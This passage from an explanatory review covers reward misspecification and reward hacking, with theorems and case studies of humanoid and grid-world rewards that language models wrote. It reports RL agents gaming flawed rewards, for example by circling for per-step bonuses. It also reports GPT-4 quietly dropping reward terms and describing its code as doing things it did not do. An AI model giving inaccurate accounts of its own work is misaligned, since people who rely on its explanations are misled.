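Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies that differ in their visit counts, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line, which is rare and easy to rule out.

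The 2026 paper also extends the main theorem to errors in a simulator. If the simulator differs from reality in a way that affects how policies rank, then any large enough set of policies contains two whose order in the simulator is the reverse of their order in reality. For simulators, restricting the choice to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that a harmless simplification exists. A robot trained in simulation can have both problems because its reward and its simulated physics are both approximations.

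The theorem is less alarming for someone designing a reward than it sounds, because it proves only that the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It doesn't show how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is, or whether training would find it. If the terms can vary independently, even two reward functions whose weights differ by 1% are hackable relative to each other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states and actions, which walking robots have, although the picture of two uphill directions suggests that a similar result would hold.

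*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which counts a trained policy as reward hacking only if it does worse by the true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition for some of its results and notes that it is less strict. The definition misses some failures that a designer would care about. If the base policy is a slow shuffle, a robot that was supposed to run but hops quickly instead might count as an improvement.

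### What happens to omitted terms

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage an incomplete reward can do, which the hackability theorem doesn't show. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is none.

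If this process converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources on an attribute the reward includes.

Leaving out some of what a person values need not be a disaster. In an example based on content recommendation, a person values four attributes equally. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best choice gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two attributes, the robot raises those to about 7.1 each and lets the others drop to zero, for a total of about 14.

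To guarantee an arbitrarily bad outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, no matter which attributes the objective includes. Under some technical assumptions, steadily diminishing returns on each attribute are enough to satisfy the first condition.

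For robots, the second condition is often more informative. If a reward function leaves out torque, the robot may use as much as its motors allow. The damage from leaving out a term therefore depends on what else limits the quantity that term would have controlled. A term may seem unnecessary in a simulator where the robot can't break, but matter a great deal on real hardware.

In the model, revising the reward as the robot works also improves the person's utility at each stage, provided that the objective always covers the attributes that matter most at the time and the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly between revisions. But this requires someone who knows which attributes matter most. A fitness score that leaves out the same attribute as the reward is no substitute for that knowledge.

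### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divided flawed rewards into three classes, which they illustrated with traffic:

- Misweighting means that the reward has the right terms but the wrong weights. If the true goal combines short journeys with gentle acceleration, a reward that gives acceleration too little weight will cause too many emissions.
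- An ontological error means that the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average speed instead of average journey time.
- A scope error means that the reward measures the right thing in too limited an area. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

In the running example, the weights that favour standing still are a case of misweighting. The one-legged hop is closest to an ontological error, since Pan and colleagues also use that label for a reward that leaves something out. Measuring balance only on flat ground would be a scope error. Changing the weights fully fixes only misweighting, so a search that adjusts only the weights can't be relied on to fix the other two errors.

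To see how much harm each kind of error does, Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks usually earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward. This happened for one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with a scope error. These results fit the idea that wrong weights are often the milder problem, but nine cases that the researchers built themselves can't show which kind of error is most dangerous in general.

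In the traffic experiment, the agent controlled some of the cars that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because some people never got onto the highway.

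In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A reward that worked well with a small network can therefore fail with a larger one, with no gradual decline as a warning. Longer training can have a similar effect. In the Atari game, training on a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement improved the true reward at first, then made it worse.

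Checking that the flawed reward and the true reward are correlated is not enough to rule out reward hacking either. In most cases the correlation was strong, even among the episodes of a fully trained agent, and reward hacking still occurred. Only the traffic reward based on average speed had a negative correlation. The correlation is measured on behaviour the agent already shows, so it may not hold for new behaviour that the agent finds during training and that scores higher on the flawed reward.

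### When more weight lowers the score

These results all concern which policy a reward function favours. A study from a different setting shows that the weights can also affect whether the learning algorithm finds that policy. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined scores for syntax (whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation), readability, and faithfulness to the description.

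When Rombach and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, Llama 3.1 8B reached a syntax score of 0.926. When they gave syntax 60% of the weight and the other two scores 20% each, its syntax score fell to 0.662. The other two scores also fell, and the number of valid diagrams dropped from 102 to 82 out of 105. The change had little effect on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, whose syntax score went from 0.888 to 0.881, a difference that was not significant.

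Training failed to find a policy that would have scored much higher on the syntax-heavy reward, so this was not reward hacking. Under that reward, valid diagrams from the Llama model trained with equal weights would have averaged about 0.86, while those from the model trained on the syntax-heavy reward averaged about 0.68.

Rombach and colleagues think the cause is how the algorithm learns. It generates four diagrams for each description and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If syntax dominates the reward and all four diagrams have similar syntax, their scores differ mostly because of noise, and the model drifts. They did not test this explanation directly.

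Rombach and colleagues also trained models on two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, run on separate code, to check whether the implementation made a difference. The two Llama models scored 0.869 and 0.926 on syntax, so a gap of about 0.06 can arise without any change in the weights. The drop to 0.662 is more than four times as large and so is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers tested only one set of unequal weights. PPO-trained robots learn differently from language models trained by comparing groups of answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robots.

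## Velocity, balance, deviation and action terms in humanoid rewards

The one-legged hop in the previous section was invented, but a real training run also produced one. Ma and colleagues published a conversation in which a person and GPT-4 tried to get a simulated humanoid to run properly. The first two corrections each replaced one odd gait with another, and the second produced a hop on one foot.

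The task was the same as in Eureka's automatic search, but GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comments replaced the training statistics. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would not require expertise. They published all five reward functions and all four comments, so anyone can compare what a term was meant to do with what it computed.

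### From squat jumps to hopping

The first reward function was forward speed minus two penalties:

R = v − c₁(a₁² + a₂² + … + a₂₁²) − c₂n

Here v is the forward speed, the a's are the commands to the robot's 21 joints, n is the number of joints near the end of their range, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the torso tilted too far, the robot received a fixed penalty instead and the episode ended.

The robot learned to move by squat jumping. The reward function doesn't distinguish this from running, because neither penalty depends on whether the legs alternate.

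The person asked for forward running, and GPT-4 added three terms, meant to reward alternating legs, penalise having both feet off the ground, and reward an upright torso. The person called the resulting gait a "duck walk", in which the legs alternated but the torso stayed very low.

The upright term allowed this because it measures tilt, not height. It equals the cosine of the angle between the torso and the vertical, so a robot that squats with its torso vertical gets the full reward of 1. The check for falling also ignored height and ended the episode if the torso tilted by more than about 41 degrees.

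The benchmark's hand-designed reward ends the episode when the torso drops below a set height, as the copy of NVIDIA's code in the robotics library Rofunc shows. GPT-4's function takes the same 16 inputs in the same order, including this minimum height, which it never uses.

In the third round, GPT-4 doubled the weight on the upright term, added the torso's height as a reward term, and set the reward to −1 whenever the torso was less than 1 metre high. The code adds the height term afterwards, so a robot with its torso at 0.9 metres received −0.1. A crouching robot now lost all its reward for speed, which removed the incentive for the duck walk. The robot began to hop forward on one foot instead. A hopping robot can be fast, upright and tall, so the new terms didn't prevent this.

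In response, GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally and a rule that set the reward to −1 if the torso rotated too fast. It dropped the height reward and the penalty for a low torso without mentioning this in its explanation. The explanation described a larger reward for staying upright, but the weight stayed at 2. Eureka's prompts normally include the previous reward function, so the missing terms were presumably in the prompt for GPT-4 to copy.

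The next comment asked GPT-4 to put the low-torso penalty back. Unlike the other comments, this one was about the code rather than the robot's movement, so someone who had only watched the videos could not have made it. GPT-4 apologised and restored the penalty, but not the height reward, which nobody had asked it to restore.

### What the "leg" and "foot" terms measured

GPT-4's functions read the robot's state from a list of 108 numbers and select entries by position. For the legs, GPT-4 used entries 12 and 13, and for the feet it used entries 54 and 55, counting from 0. The environment code in Eureka's prompt shows the order of the list:

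| Entries | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso |
| 1–11 | Velocity, rotation and orientation of the torso |
| 12–32 | Positions of the 21 joints |
| 33–53 | Velocities of the joints |
| 54–74 | Forces at the joints |
| 75–86 | Readings from the force sensors on the feet |
| 87–107 | The latest actions |

Entries 12 and 13 are therefore the positions of the first two joints, both in the waist, and entries 54 and 55 are the forces at those joints. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists the joints by name for a jumping version of this humanoid, starting with three waist joints, followed by the right leg, the left leg and the arms. Debian's *humanoid.xml*, which describes a similar robot, also puts the waist before the hips. So the "leg" term rewarded a difference between the positions of two waist joints, and the "foot" term did not measure anything at the feet.

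The foot term has a second error. It counts how many of the selected entries are exactly zero, but the code doesn't specify a separate count for each robot. Training runs many copies of the robot in parallel, and the function counts the zeros across all of them and subtracts the total from every robot's reward. A robot that jumps therefore loses the same amount as one that keeps a foot on the ground. The size of the deduction depends on how often those forces were exactly zero, which can't be determined from the code alone.

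Correcting the positions would not have been enough, because a sensor reading of zero doesn't show that a foot is in the air. According to *Force Sensors*, a page from the simulator's manual, the sensors measure net force, which is also zero for a body resting on the ground.

The leg term would have failed even with the right entries, because it rewards the absolute difference between two positions at a single moment. If that difference follows a sine wave between −D and D as the robot runs, its average absolute value is 2D/π, or about 0.64D. A robot that holds one leg forward and hops on the other keeps the difference at D and earns more. Alternation is a pattern over time, so a term that rewards it must take into account what the legs did before.

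The fourth round's penalty for unequal leg use read the same two waist joints. If p and q are their positions, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the two "leg" terms together give

|p − q| − |p + q − 1|

This is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when one joint is at its upper limit and the other is anywhere in the lower half of its range. A robot could get nearly all of this reward at every step by keeping its waist twisted or bent, without moving its legs.

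None of this explains why the legs alternated in the second round, or why the robot eventually stopped hopping. Perhaps alternating steps were faster, or the limit on the torso's rotation made hopping harder. Chance may also have played a part. But the final reward function still contained no working term that compared the legs or detected which foot was on the ground.

Watching the robot didn't reveal the errors in the code, and GPT-4's explanations made them harder to notice. After each revision, GPT-4 wrote that the function encouraged alternating legs and penalised jumping. A person who checked only whether the robot moved better had no reason to doubt these explanations.

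### A slower robot that people preferred

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 students who had not worked on the project and whose experience with reinforcement learning varied widely. One video showed a humanoid trained on the final reward from the conversation, and the other showed a humanoid trained on the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained on the reward from the conversation, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues described its gait as safer and more stable.

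Eureka's fitness function for this task measures forward speed, so it ranks these two robots in the opposite order from most of the students. The study is small and compared only one video of each kind, so we can't tell from it how often human comments improve the gait. It is still good evidence that the fastest humanoid the search found was not the one people wanted.

*STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generated rewards for a different humanoid, with 16 joints, and described the running that Eureka's rewards produced as awkward, inefficient and poorly balanced. Its own system produced a more fluid sprint.

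Wu and colleagues prompted the language model to imitate Usain Bolt, with a forward lean of 20 to 25 degrees, knees bent by 90 to 120 degrees during the swing, and arms moving opposite to the legs. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the system as free of task-specific prompts. If Eureka received only its usual one-sentence task, much of the difference between the two systems' results may come from people describing the gait in advance.

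### Raising the weight on speed

ICPL, built by Yu, Tan and colleagues, replaces written comments with choices between videos. In each round, a language model writes six working reward functions and the system trains a robot on each. A person picks the best and worst videos. The model then receives the reward functions behind those two videos, their training statistics and a history of earlier favourites, and writes six more. Five rounds take 49 pairwise comparisons, including those used to pick an overall winner.

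To test the method on many tasks without recruiting people, Yu and colleagues also simulated the choices by letting the task's score pick the best and worst reward functions. One of these simulated runs shows how the weights changed on the humanoid running task. The first reward function was

R = 0.5 speed + 0.25 deviation + 0.25 action

with the terms

speed = exp(v − 5)

deviation = exp(−0.5|v − 5|)

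action = exp(−0.1(a₁² + a₂² + … + a₂₁²))

The best reward function in each round had these weights:

| Round | Speed | Deviation | Action | Upright | Other changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | 5.803 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | None | 6.113 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | Action term made steeper | 7.915 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | Deviation and action terms made gentler | 8.125 |
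| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Upright term added | 8.233 |

The evidence is weak that the robot got faster because speed got more weight. Only the step from round 1 to round 2 changed the weights alone, and the score rose by 0.31. Across five repetitions of the whole search, the final score had a standard deviation of 0.93. That spread is only a rough guide for judging one revision, but it suggests that chance could explain a gain of this size.

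The exponential in the speed term also mattered far more than the term's weight. The term grows by a factor of 11 as a robot speeds up from 5.8 to 8.2 metres per second, while its weight never changed by more than a factor of 1.6. The speed term makes up at least 73% of the reward for a robot running at 5.8 metres per second under the first reward function, and at least 98% at 8.2 metres per second under the last.

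The upright term in round 5 therefore had almost no influence on a fast robot. Tipping from vertical to horizontal lowers its reward by 0.063 per step. At 8 metres per second, the robot can offset that by speeding up by less than half a centimetre per second. The score still rose slightly when GPT-4 added the term, and Yu and colleagues described the resulting rewards as more effectively aligned with the task description.

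The score is forward speed, measured as in Eureka. It leaves out posture, effort, the risk of a fall, and whether both legs do the work. A robot that hops at 8.2 metres per second scores higher than one that runs at 8.1. Since the simulated choices were also based on this score, this run shows that the model can improve a reward using only rankings, but not that it can learn what people would prefer to see.

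### A jump that met the metric

To better test human preferences, Yu and colleagues asked for the humanoid to "jump like a real human", which no standard score measures. The most common result was a "leg-lift jump". The robot raised one leg to lift its centre of mass, pushed off with the other, and then lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer.

The leg-lift jump counts as a jump by the simplest measure, which is whether the robot gets far enough off the ground. Yu and colleagues think a search guided by this measure would probably have selected it. They also found that reward functions of this kind improved little in later rounds and did not lead to a more human-like jump.

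In the first round, a volunteer passed over a robot that had technically succeeded and chose one that looked more promising, which seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A search that ranks candidates by height could not have made that choice. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off.

Yu and colleagues then asked 20 other volunteers to compare this jump with the best one obtained without feedback. For the jump without feedback, the model wrote 180 reward functions, and a volunteer chose the best of the resulting videos. Seventeen of the 20 preferred the jump guided by feedback. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. As in Eureka's study, though, the votes concern a single pair of videos, and the volunteers were all students in their twenties.

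The reward functions from this run don't explain the result well. All six have the same four terms, which reward upward movement, staying in one place, low forces on the feet, and leg joints near their zero positions. Apart from one change to how the last term averages the joints, the functions differ only in the constants inside the exponentials. No term compares the two legs or requires the robot to leave the ground.

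The leg-joint term discourages the jump the volunteer wanted. From the fifth round on, the term falls below 1% of its maximum when the average bend reaches 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, yet the robot bent both legs. The human-like jump may have come more from the choice of videos than from the code. If so, retraining with the same final reward function could bring back the leg-lift jump.

The code does read the correct joints, unlike GPT-4's code in Eureka's conversation. The likely reason is that the prompt named each joint, so the model didn't have to work out which position in a long list belonged to a knee. (Yu and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-4o, for the runs with volunteers.)

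### What each term leaves open

Speed terms don't specify a gait, and some don't specify a direction either. In Eureka's conversation, the reward used the robot's velocity relative to its own body, so a robot running in circles would have received as much reward as one running straight. The conversation didn't use the fitness function, which would have exposed this, so only the person watching could have noticed. People don't judge speed precisely, though. In the first round of one ICPL run, a volunteer chose a humanoid that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94 because the two ran in slightly different directions.

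Balance terms usually measure tilt, height or both, but neither shows which feet are supporting the robot. These terms can also penalise good running. A sprinter's lean of 25 degrees reduces the upright term in Eureka's conversation from 1 to about 0.91. The term has a weight of 2, so the robot loses as much reward as it would by slowing down by 0.19 metres per second.

A deviation term constrains only the quantity it refers to. In ICPL's first reward function, "deviation" meant the difference from a speed of 5 metres per second, so the term did nothing to keep the robot on course or in a normal posture. It also didn't hold the speed at 5, because above that speed the reward from the speed term always grew faster than the deviation term shrank. The deviation term was mainly useful for getting the robot moving, since it provided about three quarters of the extra reward when a stationary robot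 sped up slightly.

Action terms limit total effort but don't ensure a sensible gait. If the penalty is on squared actions, pushing off with two legs at half strength is penalised half as much as pushing off with one leg at full strength. The penalty can therefore favour jumping with both legs over running, where the legs push one at a time. This may have contributed to the squat jumps in Eureka's first round, though the penalty's weight was perhaps too small to matter.

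In the volunteer-guided ICPL run on the running task, the action penalty was largest for the smallest actions, because the model subtracted exp(−x), where x was the total size of the actions. The spin penalty that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka's robot hand had the same flaw. In the ICPL run, the penalties on joint forces and unnatural poses had it too, and it remained through all five rounds. Yu and colleagues nevertheless described the three ICPL terms as discouraging excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions.

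Because the three penalties had little effect, the model reduced their temperatures from 1 to 0.1 in the second round to make them "more significant". This had the opposite effect. For x = 1, the penalty before weighting fell from 0.37 to 0.00005. With weights of at most 0.02, the three terms together could reduce the reward by at most 0.06 per step, so the error probably did little harm. Such small penalties also meant that the robot trained without any effective limit on effort or posture.

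## Flooding, misread interfaces and weak bonuses in grid-world rewards

An agent in a grid world either completes its task or doesn't, whereas people can disagree about whether a humanoid runs properly. This makes it easier to count how often generated rewards fail and to work out why. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did most of their experiments in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles on a grid of squares. They used nine of these puzzles, along with two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target and two in which a simulated robot runs or hops.

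In DoorKey, the puzzle they studied most closely, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives a reward of 0 for failure. For success, the reward is

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

In KeyCorridor, the agent must get a key from another room, unlock a door and pick up the ball behind it. An untrained agent rarely does all three in the right order. In LavaGap, the agent must cross a strip of lava through a single gap.

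Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO under five conditions. The first used only the environment's reward. The second added a one-shot reward from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the third added a reward that the model had revised after short trials. The fourth used a hand-designed reward, and the fifth added random network distillation, a general-purpose bonus for unfamiliar situations. Most conditions had 10 random seeds, each with its own generated reward.

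For the refined rewards, the model's first draft got a trial of 500 training episodes. If the agent succeeded in fewer than 95% of them, the model received its own code, the success rate, the mean reward and a fixed list of three common mistakes. It also received any of these automatic warnings that applied:

- "Reward hacking", if the mean reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%.
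- "Shaping too weak", if the mean reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%.
- "Plateau", if success had stalled after more than 1,000 episodes, which can't happen in a 500-episode trial.

After up to three revisions of the reward, a new agent trained on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds. The LavaGap figures are the corrected ones from the paper's October 2026 revision.

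| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 64.3 ± 32.6 | 88.8 ± 16.7 | 63.6 ± 15.2 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
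| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

On the other three puzzles, no condition got above 7.4%. The exploration bonus did well on LavaGap (85.5%) but solved almost no episodes of DoorKey-8×8, even after Wang and colleagues tried three different weights for the bonus.

One-shot rewards helped most on tasks the agent had little chance of solving without them, and sometimes did harm on tasks it could already learn. Agents solved the small version of DoorKey almost every time with the plain reward, but only 85% of the time with a one-shot reward. In FourRooms, every kind of added reward lowered success, including the hand-designed one.

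The refined rewards clearly beat the hand-designed ones on KeyCorridor and LavaGap, but those hand-designed rewards were weak. One solved only 29% of episodes, and the one for LavaGap did no better than adding nothing. On DoorKey-8×8, where the hand-designed reward worked every time, the refined rewards only came close. Wang and colleagues don't claim that generated rewards are better in general.

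### A bonus for every forward step

One of the generated rewards for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a lot of reward but completing the task in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing.

The longer an episode lasts, the larger the bonus can become. The thesis *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for DoorKey-8×8, ten times the number of squares. The limit of 360 for the 6×6 version in *StructRL* (2026) follows the same rule. Over 640 steps, the forward bonus could reach 12.8, while reaching the goal always earns less than 1.

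An agent that walks in circles also has to turn, so it can't collect the full 12.8. If it goes around a block of four squares, it turns as often as it moves and collects 6.4. An agent that reaches the goal in 18 steps earns 0.97 for the goal and at most 0.36 in bonuses.

Discounting greatly narrows the gap. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, circling the small block is worth about 1.0, roughly the same as reaching the goal in 18 steps. A larger loop, with four forward steps for every turn, is worth about 1.6. Circling can still be the better policy, but not by the factor of five or ten seen without discounting.

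The order in which the agent discovers the rewards probably matters too. It gets the forward bonus the first time it moves, but it may not reach the goal for hundreds of episodes, and by then it may have settled into circling.

With another seed, the model made a milder version of this mistake and later fixed it. Its first draft gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key while the door was still closed. The per-step bonus went against the prompt's instruction to give each bonus only once. The draft also subtracted 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the episode.

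Under this reward, an agent that picked up the key early and never opened the door would collect almost 4 per episode without discounting, compared with about 1.5 for finishing in 18 steps. With discounting, finishing is slightly better, at about 1.3 against 1.1, which may be why the agent still succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes with this draft.

The next two drafts reached 67% and 78% in their trials, and the final reward reached 99% after full training. Wang and colleagues list four improvements in the final version:

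- The model removed the bonus for holding the key.
- It raised the door bonus to 0.3.
- It replaced the late penalty with one for staying on the same square for more than 60 steps.
- It added a way to track the agent's progress across the grid.

However, the published code for the last item only records the furthest column the agent has reached and never adds anything to the reward. That leaves one-time bonuses for the key and the door, and a penalty for getting stuck. Wang and colleagues describe their one-time bonuses as rough approximations to potential-based shaping, without its guarantee.

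The final reward is therefore simpler than its explanation. It is also close to the first draft without the flooding, which suggests that removing the per-step bonus was the most important fix, although the two drafts in between rewarded progress across the grid.

### Misread actions and invented fields

In MiniGrid, the main problem was that the model misunderstood the environment or its code. Wang and colleagues labelled the main fault in each of 49 reward functions that had gone through refinement, drawn from all their environments. They found 23 cases of flooding, 17 misunderstandings, and 9 cases that were rare, mixed or unclear. Most of the flooding was in continuous control.

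All 49 functions came from the refinement process, and the researchers who proposed the categories also assigned the labels, so these counts are not failure rates for generated rewards. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same functions and agreed with the researchers on 35. It agreed on all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding.

A common mistake in some functions was to treat MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward, so a bonus meant for moving right could reward the agent for turning on the spot. The model made this mistake even though its prompt included the correct numbers.

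In other cases, the model used a field that the environment doesn't provide. The functions that Wang and colleagues published substitute a default value, such as an empty string, for any missing field, so the code still runs but never gives the bonus. The error in the humanoid reward, which treated two waist joints as legs, was harder to spot because the code read actual values from the wrong joints.

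The automatic warnings can't identify either mistake. A bonus that depends on an invented field produces little reward and probably little success, which matches the "shaping too weak" warning. A model that followed this warning might double a bonus that the agent could never collect. The fixed list of mistakes is more useful here because it specifies that action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward.

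Documentation written by people can mislead a model too. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page lists the "drop" and "toggle" actions as unused. But the agent needs "toggle" to unlock the door, and it must drop the key before picking up the ball because it can carry only one object. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because their prompt listed both actions.

More information about the environment isn't always better, either. Wang and colleagues gave the reward functions a text field that reported events such as "opened door". When they removed it, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell by only 2 percentage points, since the model could tell from what the agent was carrying whether it had the key. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 55% to 87%. They found that the field also reported events involving irrelevant objects, which led the model to write overly specific rewards. The size of this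 gain is very uncertain because they ran only five seeds per version.

### Bonuses too small to guide

The third type of failure is a bonus too small to affect what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues found only one clear case among the 49 functions. The prompt may have helped prevent more cases, since it recommended bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 and gave the goal's value as about 1.

The warning for weak shaping is based on the mean reward, not the size of the bonuses. Suppose the model gives a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, and the agent picks it up in one episode out of three. The mean reward is then about 0.07, and the warning appears if the agent rarely reaches the goal. The bonus could be too small, or the agent could have picked up the key too rarely to learn from it. A bonus for approaching the key might help more than a larger one for picking it up.

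The warning may still be useful despite this ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues removed it in a test with three seeds, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93% to 64%.

### How much depends on the draft

One-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 have an average success rate of 58% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The seeds must have split into some that nearly always succeeded and some that nearly always failed. But each seed had a different reward function as well as a different training run, so the spread alone can't show which of these caused the split.

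Wang and colleagues separated them with a crossed design. They took five generated rewards and five training seeds, trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations, and estimated how much of the variance came from the choice of reward:

V = (M₁ − M₂) / 5

M₁ measures how much the average results of the five rewards differ, and M₂ measures the variation that neither the reward nor the seed explains. The formula subtracts M₂ because even five equally good rewards would have slightly different averages by chance. A similar formula gives the variance due to the training seed. The remaining variance includes variation that arises when a particular reward works well only with particular seeds.

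The table shows each source's share of the variance, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Generated reward | Training seed | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey result is reasonably clear. In that task, whether a run succeeded depended almost entirely on which reward the model had written. The intervals for the other tasks are so wide that the estimates are only weak evidence. For Hopper, the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

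If the estimates are roughly right, how far a search like Eureka's can rely on a single training run per candidate depends on the task. On DoorKey, one run would be an excellent test, since the correlation between its result and the quality of the reward would be about 0.98 (the square root of 0.96). On Hopper, the correlation would be only about 0.27.

The 7% share for Hopper means that these five rewards led to similar results, compared with the variation from other sources. A different reward with a serious mistake could still ruin the training. Hopper also comes with a reward that already guides the robot at every step, so the model's additions may have made less difference.

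### Whether the diagnosis repairs the reward

On both DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, refined rewards did significantly better than one-shot rewards, even after Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Extra training doesn't explain the difference. Agents with one-shot rewards reached 58% on DoorKey-8×8 and 55% on KeyCorridor when they trained for 4,500 episodes, the total that refinement used, including its trials. It is less clear which part of refinement caused the improvement.

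Wang and colleagues first tested whether the model just needed another attempt. They gave it the success rate and mean reward, told it the results were suboptimal, and asked for a better function, without the warnings or the list of common mistakes. Success was 69% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12% on KeyCorridor, compared with 98% and 87% for the full method. The KeyCorridor result was no better than training without any added reward. The model evidently couldn't work out what to fix from the success rate and mean reward alone.

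They then restored the list of mistakes but not the warnings. Success rose to 88% on DoorKey-8×8 and 71% on KeyCorridor. The full method still did better, by 10 percentage points (interval −2 to 30) and 16 points (−14 to 47), but both differences could be due to chance. One seed with 1% success accounts for the whole gap on DoorKey-8×8; the other nine average about 97%.

Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the list. Its instructions are to avoid adding bonuses at every step, to avoid confusing action numbers with directions, and to track the agent's position if the bonuses are too weak. These instructions don't depend on how the latest trial went. People who already knew how such rewards fail wrote them, so the results don't show that the model could find the mistakes by itself.

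The DoorKey example with the key-holding bonus fits this explanation. Its three trials had success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%, which were too high to trigger the "reward hacking" or "shaping too weak" warnings, and the trials were too short to trigger the "plateau" warning. The model therefore got no warning under the published thresholds, but it still removed the flooding.

The hacking warning can also wrongly flag an agent that is making progress. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up the key and open the door, for bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3, but reaches the goal in only 10% of episodes. Its mean reward is about 0.6 and its success rate is below 20%, so the model receives a warning of reward hacking, although the agent may only need more training. In a test with three seeds, removing this warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

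That improvement may be noise, because KeyCorridor results vary widely between experiments. The 87% for the full method comes from 10 seeds: one reached 19%, another 50%, and the other eight almost 100%. Wang and colleagues ran the same method four more times as a baseline for other tests, with three to five seeds each, and it reached 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. All the runs together average about two thirds. This is still well above the 29% for the hand-designed reward, but the lead is much smaller than in the main result.

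Wang and colleagues tested two changes to the plateau warning, which could never appear in these trials, so neither change could have had any effect. When they removed the warning, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. When they changed its threshold in a separate test, success rose from 53% to 100%. Differences of around 50 points can therefore arise by chance in experiments of this size, so the other small tests on KeyCorridor can't support firm conclusions either.

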